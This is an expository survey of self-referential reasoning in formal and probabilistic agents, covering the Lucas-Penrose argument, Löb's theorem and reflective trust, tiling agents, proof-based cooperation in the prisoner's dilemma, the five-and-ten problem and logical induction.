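The comparison with humans is weaker than the term "human-level reasoning" suggests. The user's proof assumes that V is accurate, which the user has not proved. If the user trusts V because it passed many tests, the conclusion about E is only as certain as the tests make it. If V is inaccurate and answers "well-behaved" about E, the user's conclusion is false. The proof also doesn't use any fact about humans. W can certify E too, and a person whose reasoning could be written out as a program would face a version of E built from their own verdicts.

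### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later Roger Penrose, drew a much larger conclusion from Gödel's work, namely that the human mind is not a machine. The argument uses the Gödel sentence of a theory, a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to ¬□G, "G is not provable". A consistent theory does not prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a person can see this while the theory cannot prove it. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of Penrose's version, which runs roughly as follows:

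1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence, so F did not capture my reasoning after all.

The standard reply rejects line 2. People cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound, an objection that Panigrahy and Sharan trace back to Alan Turing. Hilary Putnam added in 1995 that the program for a human mind might be too long for anyone to survey, in which case nobody could prove it consistent. Without line 2, the person knows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can prove that too:

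1. If the theory proves G, it can check that proof, so it also proves □G.
2. Since G is equivalent to ¬□G, the theory then proves ¬□G as well, which is a contradiction.
3. So if the theory is consistent, it does not prove G, and that is what G states.

These steps involve only numbers that code formulas and proofs, so Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning about itself. Formalized Formal Logic, a library of computer-checked proofs, includes a proof that G is equivalent to the theory's consistency.

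People also face sentences of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists the Whiteley sentence among the objections to Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that does not show that Lucas reasons worse than everyone else.

Panigrahy and Sharan avoid Lucas's mistake. They make trust an explicit premise and say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system.

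### Claims that AI systems cannot know their own limits

Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, goes further and claims that no AI system can derive the existence of its own fundamental limits, so if a language model writes that it has limitations, people must have supplied the idea. Buono models a system as a finite set of rules for rewriting symbols, and argues that because each rule matches one pattern in one place, no sequence of rewriting steps can lead to a statement about all the rules at once. The theorem covers consistent systems that can encode their own rules.

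Peano arithmetic is a counterexample. Each step of its proofs also involves only a few formulas, yet it proves this sentence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the formalized version of Gödel's second theorem:

> ¬□⊥ → ¬□(¬□⊥)

In words, the formula means that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is a limit on every proof that Peano arithmetic could produce. Small steps can lead to such a general statement because a formula can refer to all numbers, including those that code rules and proofs. Buono's theorem assumes that the system has such a code, which gives the system the means that it lacks according to the argument.

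Buono's own example has the same problem. It has two rules for addition, 0 + x → x and s(x) + y → s(x + y), where s(x) is the number after x. Buono claims that a system cannot derive the existence of terms that its rules cannot rewrite, such as a + b where a and b are new constants. But two comparisons are enough to confirm that neither rule applies to a + b, since a is neither 0 nor of the form s(x), and even weak theories of arithmetic prove every true statement that a finite check of this kind can confirm.

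Buono also distinguishes originating a theorem about one's own limits, which a system supposedly cannot do, from understanding it once someone else supplies it. This distinction does not help for a formal theory, because a program that lists all the theory's proofs eventually reaches every theorem whose proof the theory's proof checker would accept.

Gödel's own result still stands, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its Gödel sentence. But Buono concedes in an appendix that practical language models probably do not meet the expressiveness condition. If so, the theorem would apply at most to a model combined with a separate verifier. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a language model can describe its own limits.

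Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a narrower claim, about forecasts of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster knows the starting state to within ε, the error after time t is at least Cεe^(λt), where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate and C is a constant. The error therefore exceeds a tolerance δ after, at the latest, the time

> T(ε) = (1/λ) log(δ / Cε)

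If λ is 1 per day, C is 1 and the starting error is a millionth of the tolerance, the forecast fails within about 14 days, and a thousandfold gain in precision adds only 7 more. Ganguly argues that no consistent agent can compute its own horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. To do so, it would have to decide whether its errors stay within the tolerance from every starting point, which Ganguly relates to the halting problem.

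This claim may be true, but Ganguly only sketches a proof. A full proof would have to construct chaotic environments whose error bounds encode halting questions. The sketch also relies on Gödel's second theorem, but a theory that cannot prove its own consistency can still prove many error bounds. The claim is also about a single method that works for all environments. If an agent knows λ and C for the environment it is in, it can put its own ε into the formula and work out that its forecasts will fail within 14 days.

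## A theorem prover that knows a proof exists but has not carried it out

The user who certified program E assumed that V is accurate, which V could not prove. A theorem prover lacks a similar assumption about its own proofs, so it may be unable to use a result even after proving that a proof of it exists. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine M that reasons in a formal theory S, which contains Peano arithmetic. M's designers allow it to take some action, such as installing a new motor controller, once it has proved a sentence A, such as "the controller never exceeds the speed limit". M finds a short proof of □A, the statement that A has a proof in S. The proof of A itself is far too long for M to carry out. M's rule requires a proof of A, and S has no general way to derive A from □A, so M cannot act.

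Weaver calls this the problem of reflective trust. He adapted most of his cases from a 2013 manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Such sentences do exist, and Rohit Parikh described some in 1971. Let H be the sentence "H has no proof in S shorter than 10^100 characters." M can reason as follows:

1. If H has a proof shorter than 10^100 characters, then H has a proof.
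2. If H has no such proof, a search through all shorter texts would confirm this, and a record of the search would be a proof of H.

Either way, H has a proof, so M has proved □H in two lines. But if S is sound, H is true, and every proof of H has at least 10^100 characters, which is more than any physical memory could hold.

The same gap between proving □A and proving A arises when a second machine finds the proof. Suppose M builds an assistant that looks for proofs in S and reports "I have proved A." M has the assistant's code and can prove that it only reports what it has proved, so the report establishes □A but not A. Weaver points out that M still has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although M has already proved that the check will succeed.

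In both cases M lacks the sentence □A → A, and Löb's theorem explains why S cannot supply it. Adding the sentence still seems harmless, because the designers already assume that S is sound when they let M act on S's proofs.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955, in answer to a question by Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability:

> If S proves □A → A, then S proves A.

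The proof uses a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → A. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then A". The technique that produces the Gödel sentence also produces L, whatever A is. The proof needs three facts about provability as well:

- If S proves X, then S proves □X, because S can check the proof of X.
- S proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because a proof of X → Y and a proof of X together make a proof of Y.
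- S proves □X → □□X, which is the checking fact stated inside S.

Now suppose that S proves □A → A. Then S also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), by checking the proof of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), by distributing □ over the arrow.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), by distributing □ again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
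8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. □L, by checking the proof of line 8.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any A. The assumption comes in only at line 7, and three lines later S has proved A, even if A is false.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates the danger with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture. If S proved the statement "if the hypothesis is provable, then it is true", S would also prove the hypothesis, and if the hypothesis is false, S would have proved something false. Yet the statement is tempting to accept even before knowing whether the hypothesis is true. When A is the contradiction ⊥, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if S proves its own consistency, □⊥ → ⊥, then S proves ⊥.

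S therefore proves □A → A only when it also proves A, so M cannot use the conditional as a general rule. S does prove □H → H, because it proves H, but M cannot write out a proof of this conditional either. If □H → H had a short proof, M could combine it with the two-line proof of □H to get a short proof of H, but H has no short proof.

### Accepting □A as a licence

The simplest repair is to leave S unchanged and change M's rule so that M may act on □A whenever it may act on A. This resolves the cases of both H and the assistant.

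The new rule relies only on an assumption the designers have already made, that S is sound. If S is sound and proves □A, then A has a proof, and so A is true.

Weaver gives a case that the repair does not cover. Suppose M may act once it establishes that "A(n) holds for every number n", and let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If n codes no such proof, S can prove A(n) by checking n. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). M can carry out this argument in S, so it can prove that □A(n) holds for every n. But "A(n) holds for every n" states that S is consistent, which a consistent S cannot prove. A sound S also cannot prove that it has a proof of its own consistency, so the new rule does not let M act.

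M might also prove "A or □A" without proving either half. Each half would license the action, but the disjunction does not.

Having M delete every □ before it applies its rules would not help, because deletion can turn a true statement into a false one. In Weaver's example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Removing these two references to provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

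### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own solution adds a predicate to S, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification of any kind. If A holds, then A is assertible. If every A(n) is assertible, so is "A(n) holds for every n". Another axiom states that the system's main axioms are assertible. The extended system can then work through a proof line by line to show that all its theorems are assertible. Weaver lets M act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A, which resolves every case above. For instance, M can infer from "A or □A" that A is assertible, because A and □A each imply it.

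The extended system has no axiom that lets it infer A from "A is assertible". If it had one, the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" would produce a contradiction. For the same reason, Weaver gives up the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so M cannot assume that a given sentence either is or is not assertible. The system proves that its consistency is assertible, but not that it is consistent.

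A more serious weakness is that the axioms would also hold if every sentence were assertible, including 0 = 1. To exclude this, Weaver proves, outside the system, that if S is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. Consistency of S is not enough, because if S is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every other sentence is then assertible too, and M may take any action. The designers therefore still have to assume that S is sound, although M no longer needs that assumption to act.

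### Handing over to a successor

An assistant that only reports theorems leaves the decision to M. But if M builds a successor that acts on its own, M has to approve all the successor's judgements in advance. A machine that rewrites its own code has the same problem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call agents "tiling" if they can approve successors of their own kind, which can in turn do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

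A machine can hand over to a successor by using a descending chain of theories. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic. T1 adds the sentence "if T0 proves A, then A" for every A, T2 adds the same for T1, and so on. A machine that reasons in T10 can approve a successor that reasons in T9, because T10 includes "if T9 proves A, then A" for every A. By Löb's theorem, T9 cannot prove all of these sentences itself. After ten handovers, the current machine reasons in T0 and cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T0. Each machine also proves less than its builder did, which defeats the purpose if the builder wanted an improvement.

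Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify starting the next, and no agent's theory falls below a fixed strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", and so does his own alternative. He lets the first machine act if it proves that the action makes success assertible κ1 times (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). The second machine uses κ2, the third κ3, with κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on without end. When the first machine reasons about the second, it adds one layer of assertibility to the second machine's κ2, which gives exactly the κ1 it needs.

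No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of these equations, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. But any one proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and a large enough κ1 satisfies those, so the equations introduce no contradiction. The drawback is that the κs have no definite values, and nobody can say how many layers lie between a machine's licence and actual success. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number. He doubts that the problem has a standard solution in its present form.

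### Löb-safe logics

Löb's theorem also fails if one of the facts in its proof fails. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this to logics of knowledge and belief, where □X means that an agent knows or believes X. In the standard logic of belief, an agent that believes X also believes that it believes X, which corresponds to the third fact. If the agent can form self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem follows. The logic also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom, so it believes □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, which the axiom rules out.

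Ahrenbach proposes two logics without the third fact. In one, an agent believes X only if it has some reason to think that it knows X. In the other, the agent's evidence need only leave open the possibility that it knows X. These agents do not always know that they know something, or believe that they believe it. A theorem prover cannot drop the third fact, because □X → □□X is a theorem about formal proofs, which S can check.

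The trade does not save Ahrenbach's account of knowledge either. Both of his logics keep the axiom "if the agent knows X, then X" and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let J be the sentence "the agent does not know J":

1. If the agent knows J, then J is true, so the agent does not know J.
2. So the agent does not know J. This is J itself, which is now a theorem.
3. By the rule, the agent knows J, which contradicts line 2.

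This argument is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It does not use the third fact. Ahrenbach's models avoid the contradiction only because they cannot contain a sentence like J, yet he insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow such sentences. The argument does not apply to his treatment of belief, because beliefs can be false.

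### The chocolate problem

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets a program to approve itself by changing what the program has to prove. Someone either offers the program chocolate or shows it the code of another program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. It should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every program in any chain of successors must accept chocolate too.

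Payor first calls a program good if, in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next, all the programs accept chocolate. This amounts to accepting chocolate and accepting only good successors. Bot, the first candidate, always accepts chocolate and accepts Y if there is a proof in its theory that Y is good. If the theory is sound, Bot is good, because whatever it accepts really is good. But Bot cannot prove this:

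1. Bot is good exactly if □(Y is good) → (Y is good) holds for every Y.
2. Let R be a program that refuses chocolate. The theory proves that R is not good, so "R is good" is equivalent to ⊥.
3. A proof that Bot is good would therefore give a proof of □⊥ → ⊥.
4. By Löb's theorem, the theory would then prove ⊥.

So if the theory is consistent, Bot finds no proof that it is good, and it rejects its own code.

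Payor's second definition, which we can call "safe", puts a □ in front of the condition on successors:

> X is safe if X accepts chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □(Y is safe).

The definition refers to itself only inside □, so the technique that produced L makes it legitimate. NewBot accepts chocolate, and accepts Y if □(Y is safe). NewBot is safe if, for every Y, □(Y is safe) implies □(Y is safe). This is trivially true, so the theory proves that NewBot is safe, and NewBot accepts itself. It also accepts every successor that Bot accepts, as well as Bot, which rejects its own copy.

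NewBot proves a weaker result than the designers want. Once it has a proof that Y is safe, it can prove that Y accepts chocolate. For Y's successors, it can only prove that they *provably* accept chocolate, and each further generation adds another "provably". Removing these layers requires assuming that the theory is sound. Payor shows that every safe program is good under this assumption, but it is the designers who make the assumption.

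NewBot also rejects a program that it ought to accept. IndirectBot accepts chocolate, and accepts Y if □□(Y is safe), so it looks for a proof that a proof of Y's safety exists. If the theory is sound, IndirectBot accepts exactly the same successors as NewBot. But to accept IndirectBot, NewBot needs a proof that □□(Y is safe) → □(Y is safe) for every Y. For R, which refuses chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. If the theory proved that, then by Löb's theorem, with □⊥ in the place of A, it would also prove □⊥, its own inconsistency. A sound theory does not prove this, so NewBot cannot accept IndirectBot, which is in effect M with the repaired licence.

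Payor attributes the problem to using a proof of fixed length to justify trust in proofs of any length, and suggests that trust in proofs of bounded length would help. For any particular n, S does prove "if A has a proof of at most n characters, then A", because there are only finitely many texts of that length to check. If one of them proves A, then S proves A, and if none does, S can prove that none does. But checking them all takes far longer than reading a single proof, so M gains nothing this way in the case of H.

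*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, from which Payor adapted the puzzle, includes another program that accepts itself. This program accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y always accepts chocolate and accepts no successor that the program itself would reject. It therefore excludes any Y that accepts even one successor outside the program's own set, however harmless. More recent work has partly moved away from proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

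### Two programs that prove each other's cooperation

The feature of Löb's theorem that blocks M can also produce a proof where none seemed available. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a game between two programs that can read each other's code. Each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the usual analysis predicts that both defect.

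A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then an extra comment in one copy's code would end the cooperation. It could simulate its opponent and cooperate if the opponent does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues instead propose FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise.

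It looks as if two FairBots would wait for each other and both defect. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them either predicted this or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. In fact the FairBots cooperate. Take two separately written versions, F1 and F2, and let A be "F1 cooperates with F2" and B be "F2 cooperates with F1". Peano arithmetic proves the following:

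1. □A → B and □B → A, from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Each program finds such a proof and cooperates. Line 4 has the form □X → X, which M could not obtain. Here it holds because the programs are built to cooperate when they find a proof, so it does not depend on the theory being sound. F1's proof also covers F1's own move, so F1 correctly predicts its output before producing it.

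FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if Peano arithmetic is sound. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player who replaces its FairBot with a defector gets 1 point instead of 2.

The two programs need not use the same theory. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is consistent". But the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent will defect, but this FairBot will prove that the opponent cooperates, and so will cooperate itself.

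FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it would get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduce PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. FairBot defects against such a program because there is no proof of the false statement that the program cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so PrudentBot searches for this second proof in Peano arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

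### Critch's theorem for bounded proofs

These programs search through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run them as described. Critch gives FairBot a limit of k characters: it cooperates if it finds a proof within the limit that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. This FairBot always finishes. To show that it cooperates with itself, Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for a statement p(k) about a number k:

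> Suppose S proves, for all k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k). Then S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

The theorem requires S to write numbers compactly, as in binary, and to allow abbreviations. Let E(n) bound the length of a proof that some statement has a proof of n characters. The function f must be computable, and f(k) must eventually outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

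The logarithm appears because one general argument of fixed length covers every k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down k. If k is 10^100, that takes 333 binary digits, so a proof of cooperation needs a fixed number of characters plus some multiple of 333, far below the limit.

For FairBot, p(k) is "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself", and f(k) is k. FairBot's rule makes p(k) true if there is a proof of p(k) within the limit, so the theorem applies. Critch proves that a threshold for k exists but does not calculate it. The FairBots may run out of characters and defect if k is below the threshold.

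He extends the result to programs that are not copies. Each program's search limit must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code, and the program must cooperate whenever there is a proof within that limit that the opponent cooperates. If E is proportional to n, an allowance of a little over 6ℓ² characters for an opponent of length ℓ satisfies his conditions. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, the allowance is about 6 million characters.

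A short proof can be hard to find. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 10^148 texts of 100 characters, so a program that tries them all will not finish in practice. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the computations may be intractably long, and that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial.

### A proof that makes an agent choose worse

A program that acts on proofs about itself can also cause a result that nobody wants. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. The agent first searches for a proof of what it would receive in each case. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it receives $5, and if it takes the $10 it receives $0."

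1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then receives $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10, and a conditional with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So □P → P. The agent's theory can prove this from the agent's code, and by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and P is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10.

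## A probabilistic reasoner that forecasts its own later beliefs

FairBot and Weaver's machine M act only on proofs, so an unfinished search gives them nothing to act on, whereas a reasoner that assigns probabilities can act on partial evidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives every statement of arithmetic a probability and revises it daily. Some of these statements are about long computations, and some are about the algorithm's own probabilities.

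Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain of φ before computing the digit. Only a reasoner that has already worked out every consequence of its knowledge can obey this law, so a reasoner with limited time needs a weaker one.

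### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues state the weaker requirement in terms of a stock market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and a price of 30 cents on day n means that its probability for φ that day, Pr_n(φ), is 0.3. A theorem prover slowly publishes theorems, for example all those that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters by day n. Traders are programs that buy and sell at the day's prices. They must work in polynomial time, which means that their running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets this condition:

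> No polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each share once the proof appeared. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep that price forever.

Traders often hold shares in sentences that haven't been proved or disproved, so the definition values those shares under every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects the published theorems and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its wealth, across all these labellings and all days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. This gives even unprovable sentences meaningful prices. Suppose each share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are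 worth at least $10 together. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would be estimates of whether sentences are provable.

To set prices on day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders, limiting their budgets and giving later ones less weight. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no trader on the list can exploit it.

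### Predicting a computation too long to run

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can write down provable sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on in polynomial time, then Pr_n(φ_n) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Their example is a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, but confirming it may require running the program for an enormous time. The inductor still prices the sentence near $1 by day n, once n is large enough. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price was too low, wait for the proof and collect the dollar.

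The theorem also covers sentences like Parikh's H. Let H_n be "H_n has no proof shorter than 10^n characters". Every H_n is short to write and, if the theory is consistent, has a proof. The inductor's price for H_n therefore approaches $1, while M would need at least 10^n characters to prove it. When polynomial-time traders can find no pattern in which sentences of a sequence are true, the price approaches the fraction that are true. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, "the nth digit of π is a 7" is priced at about 10 cents.

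A discussion of *World-models containing self-models* explains why it is difficult for a predictor to predict its own computation. Suppose a predictor tries every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each for t steps. The whole process takes about 2^l × t steps, so a hypothesis about the predictor has only t steps to model a computation 2^l times as long. If l is 30, the computation is about a billion times as long. One participant says the main unsolved problem is how to predict large computations with little computing power.

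Logical induction gives a partial answer. A trader does not have to simulate the market, because its orders can depend directly on the prices. It can also correct a small error without seeing the whole computation. For example, if φ is cheaper than "not not φ", it can buy φ and sell "not not φ" without knowing what φ means.

### Introspection

The prices come from a computation, so arithmetic can express statements such as "on day n, the price of φ_n is between 0.6 and 0.8". The introspection theorem concerns the inductor's prices for these statements. Take any sentences φ_n, bounds a_n and b_n, and margins δ_n that a program can write down in polynomial time, with the margins shrinking to 0. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that:

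- if Pr_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then Pr_n("a_n < Pr_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n
- if Pr_n(φ_n) is outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, then Pr_n("a_n < Pr_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n

With bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 and a margin of 0.01, a reasoner that gives φ_n a probability of 0.7 also gives a probability near 1 to the statement that φ_n's probability lies between the bounds. If it gives φ_n a probability of 0.9, it gives that statement a probability near 0. If it gives φ_n a probability of 0.605, the theorem guarantees nothing about the statement's probability, because 0.605 is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

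The inductor can do this without a record of its run. The algorithm sets all of a day's prices together, and traders would profit if the price of φ_n and the price of the statement describing that price kept failing to match. The theorem covers the inductor's outputs, not the steps that produced them. The inductor can learn patterns in its own steps only in the way it learns patterns in any other program.

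### A sentence about its own price

Let X_n be the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.5". The technique that produces the Gödel sentence also produces X_n. If the price is 0.4, X_n is true and its shares are underpriced, while if the price is 0.6, X_n is false and they are overpriced. X_n makes any confident answer wrong, as does the program Q, which answers the opposite of its own prediction.

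The paradox resistance theorem states that Pr_n(X_n) tends to 0.5. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the price is below 0.4 on infinitely many days. X_n is true on each of them, so a trader who buys a share gains at least 60 cents once the theorem prover has worked out that day's price.
2. Suppose the price is above 0.6 on infinitely many days. X_n is false on each of them, so a trader who sells a share keeps at least 60 cents.
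3. A trader who has only one such bet open at a time risks at most $1 and makes unlimited profits, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

The same argument works for any other margin around 0.5, so the price must converge to 0.5. If the sentence uses a different threshold, the price converges to that threshold.

This requires traders to respond gradually to prices. If a trader could buy one share at any price below 0.5 and sell one at 0.5 or above, it would profit at every price. So the definition allows only continuous strategies, such as buying 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, where a negative number means selling. This trader buys one share at 0.4, sells one at 0.6 and does nothing at 0.5. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for many sentences at once. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the inductor's success with paradoxes to continuity.

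By the introspection theorem, the inductor becomes almost certain that the price of X_n on day n is between 0.49 and 0.51. But it cannot resolve whether the price is below 0.5, which is the claim in X_n itself. X_n is true if the price is 0.4999 and false if it is 0.5. Over time, the proportion of true sentences among X_1 to X_n keeps returning to about one half, and no efficient trader can profit by guessing which ones are true. The uncertainty about any particular X_n is temporary, because a later computation can work out its exact price on day n.

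### Trust in later prices

The inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own future probabilities. Let f(n) be a day after day n, such as day 2^n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between Pr_n(φ_n) and the inductor's day-n expectation of Pr_f(n)(φ_n) approaches zero as n grows. This expectation is the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely the inductor considers each one on day n. Suppose n is large and φ_n is a claim about a digit of π with probability 0.1 on day n. If the inductor will have computed the digit by day f(n), the later probability will be near 0 or 1. On day n, the inductor gives about a 0.1 chance that it will be near 1, so its expected later probability is also about 0.1.

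*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a similar requirement for methods that estimate mathematical quantities from heuristic arguments, namely that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. It contrasts this deductive approach with logical induction, which gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor would conclude today if it learned that a later price would be high. Roughly, it is:

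> Pr_now(φ, given that Pr_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, up to an error that tends to 0

Suppose φ has a price of 0.1 today, and the inductor assigns a probability of 0.04 to a later price above 0.95. Then it assigns a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 to the later price being above 0.95 and φ being true. The inductor defers to the result of a computation it has not run, without knowing what would raise the price.

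The exact theorem replaces the condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above p. It compares two expectations:

> E_n(weight × truth value of φ_n) ≥ p × E_n(weight), up to an error that tends to 0

We get the rough version by dividing by E_n(weight). This is informative only if E_n(weight) does not shrink to 0, because otherwise the error may be larger than both sides.

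The weight has to rise gradually because of sentences like "on day f(n), the price of this sentence is below 0.5". The sentence is false if its price that day is 0.5 or more. Conditional on such a price, the inductor correctly assigns the sentence a probability near 0, far below the later price. If the condition is only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns about 0.5.

### How this avoids the theorem prover's obstacle

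Self-trust lets the inductor go from "a later stage of this process will support A" to "A is probably true". The rule □A → A would have played the same role for M. Löb's theorem rules out □A → A as a general rule for M, and the sentence about day f(n) is a counterexample to the corresponding exact rule for prices. The approximate rule holds because it does not depend on which side of a threshold a price falls, but the inductor has to do without certainty and exact knowledge of its own prices.

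The inductor's confidence in consistency is similarly limited. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability that no contradiction has a proof of at most g(n) symbols tends to 1 as n grows, provided the theory is consistent. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes that statement.

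M's designers could therefore let it install the motor controller once the price of "the controller never exceeds the speed limit" is above 0.999. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, suggests a similar use of prices in FairBot's game, where an agent still searching for a proof could update its confidence that the opponent cooperates. But a checker cannot confirm the sentence from a price of 0.999, so the price is not a certificate.

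### Limits of the guarantees

The theorems describe the long run and guarantee nothing about the price on any particular day. If someone replaced the inductor's prices on the first trillion days with arbitrary numbers, the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a trillion days.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for the price of a provable sentence to get close to 1. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every sentence A and error ε, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is provable. We could then search for a proof of A while checking its price against these bounds. If A is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If A is not provable, its price tends to a limit below 1, so for some ε we eventually see a price at or below 1 − ε after the computed day. We could therefore decide whether any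 sentence of Peano arithmetic is provable, which no algorithm can do.

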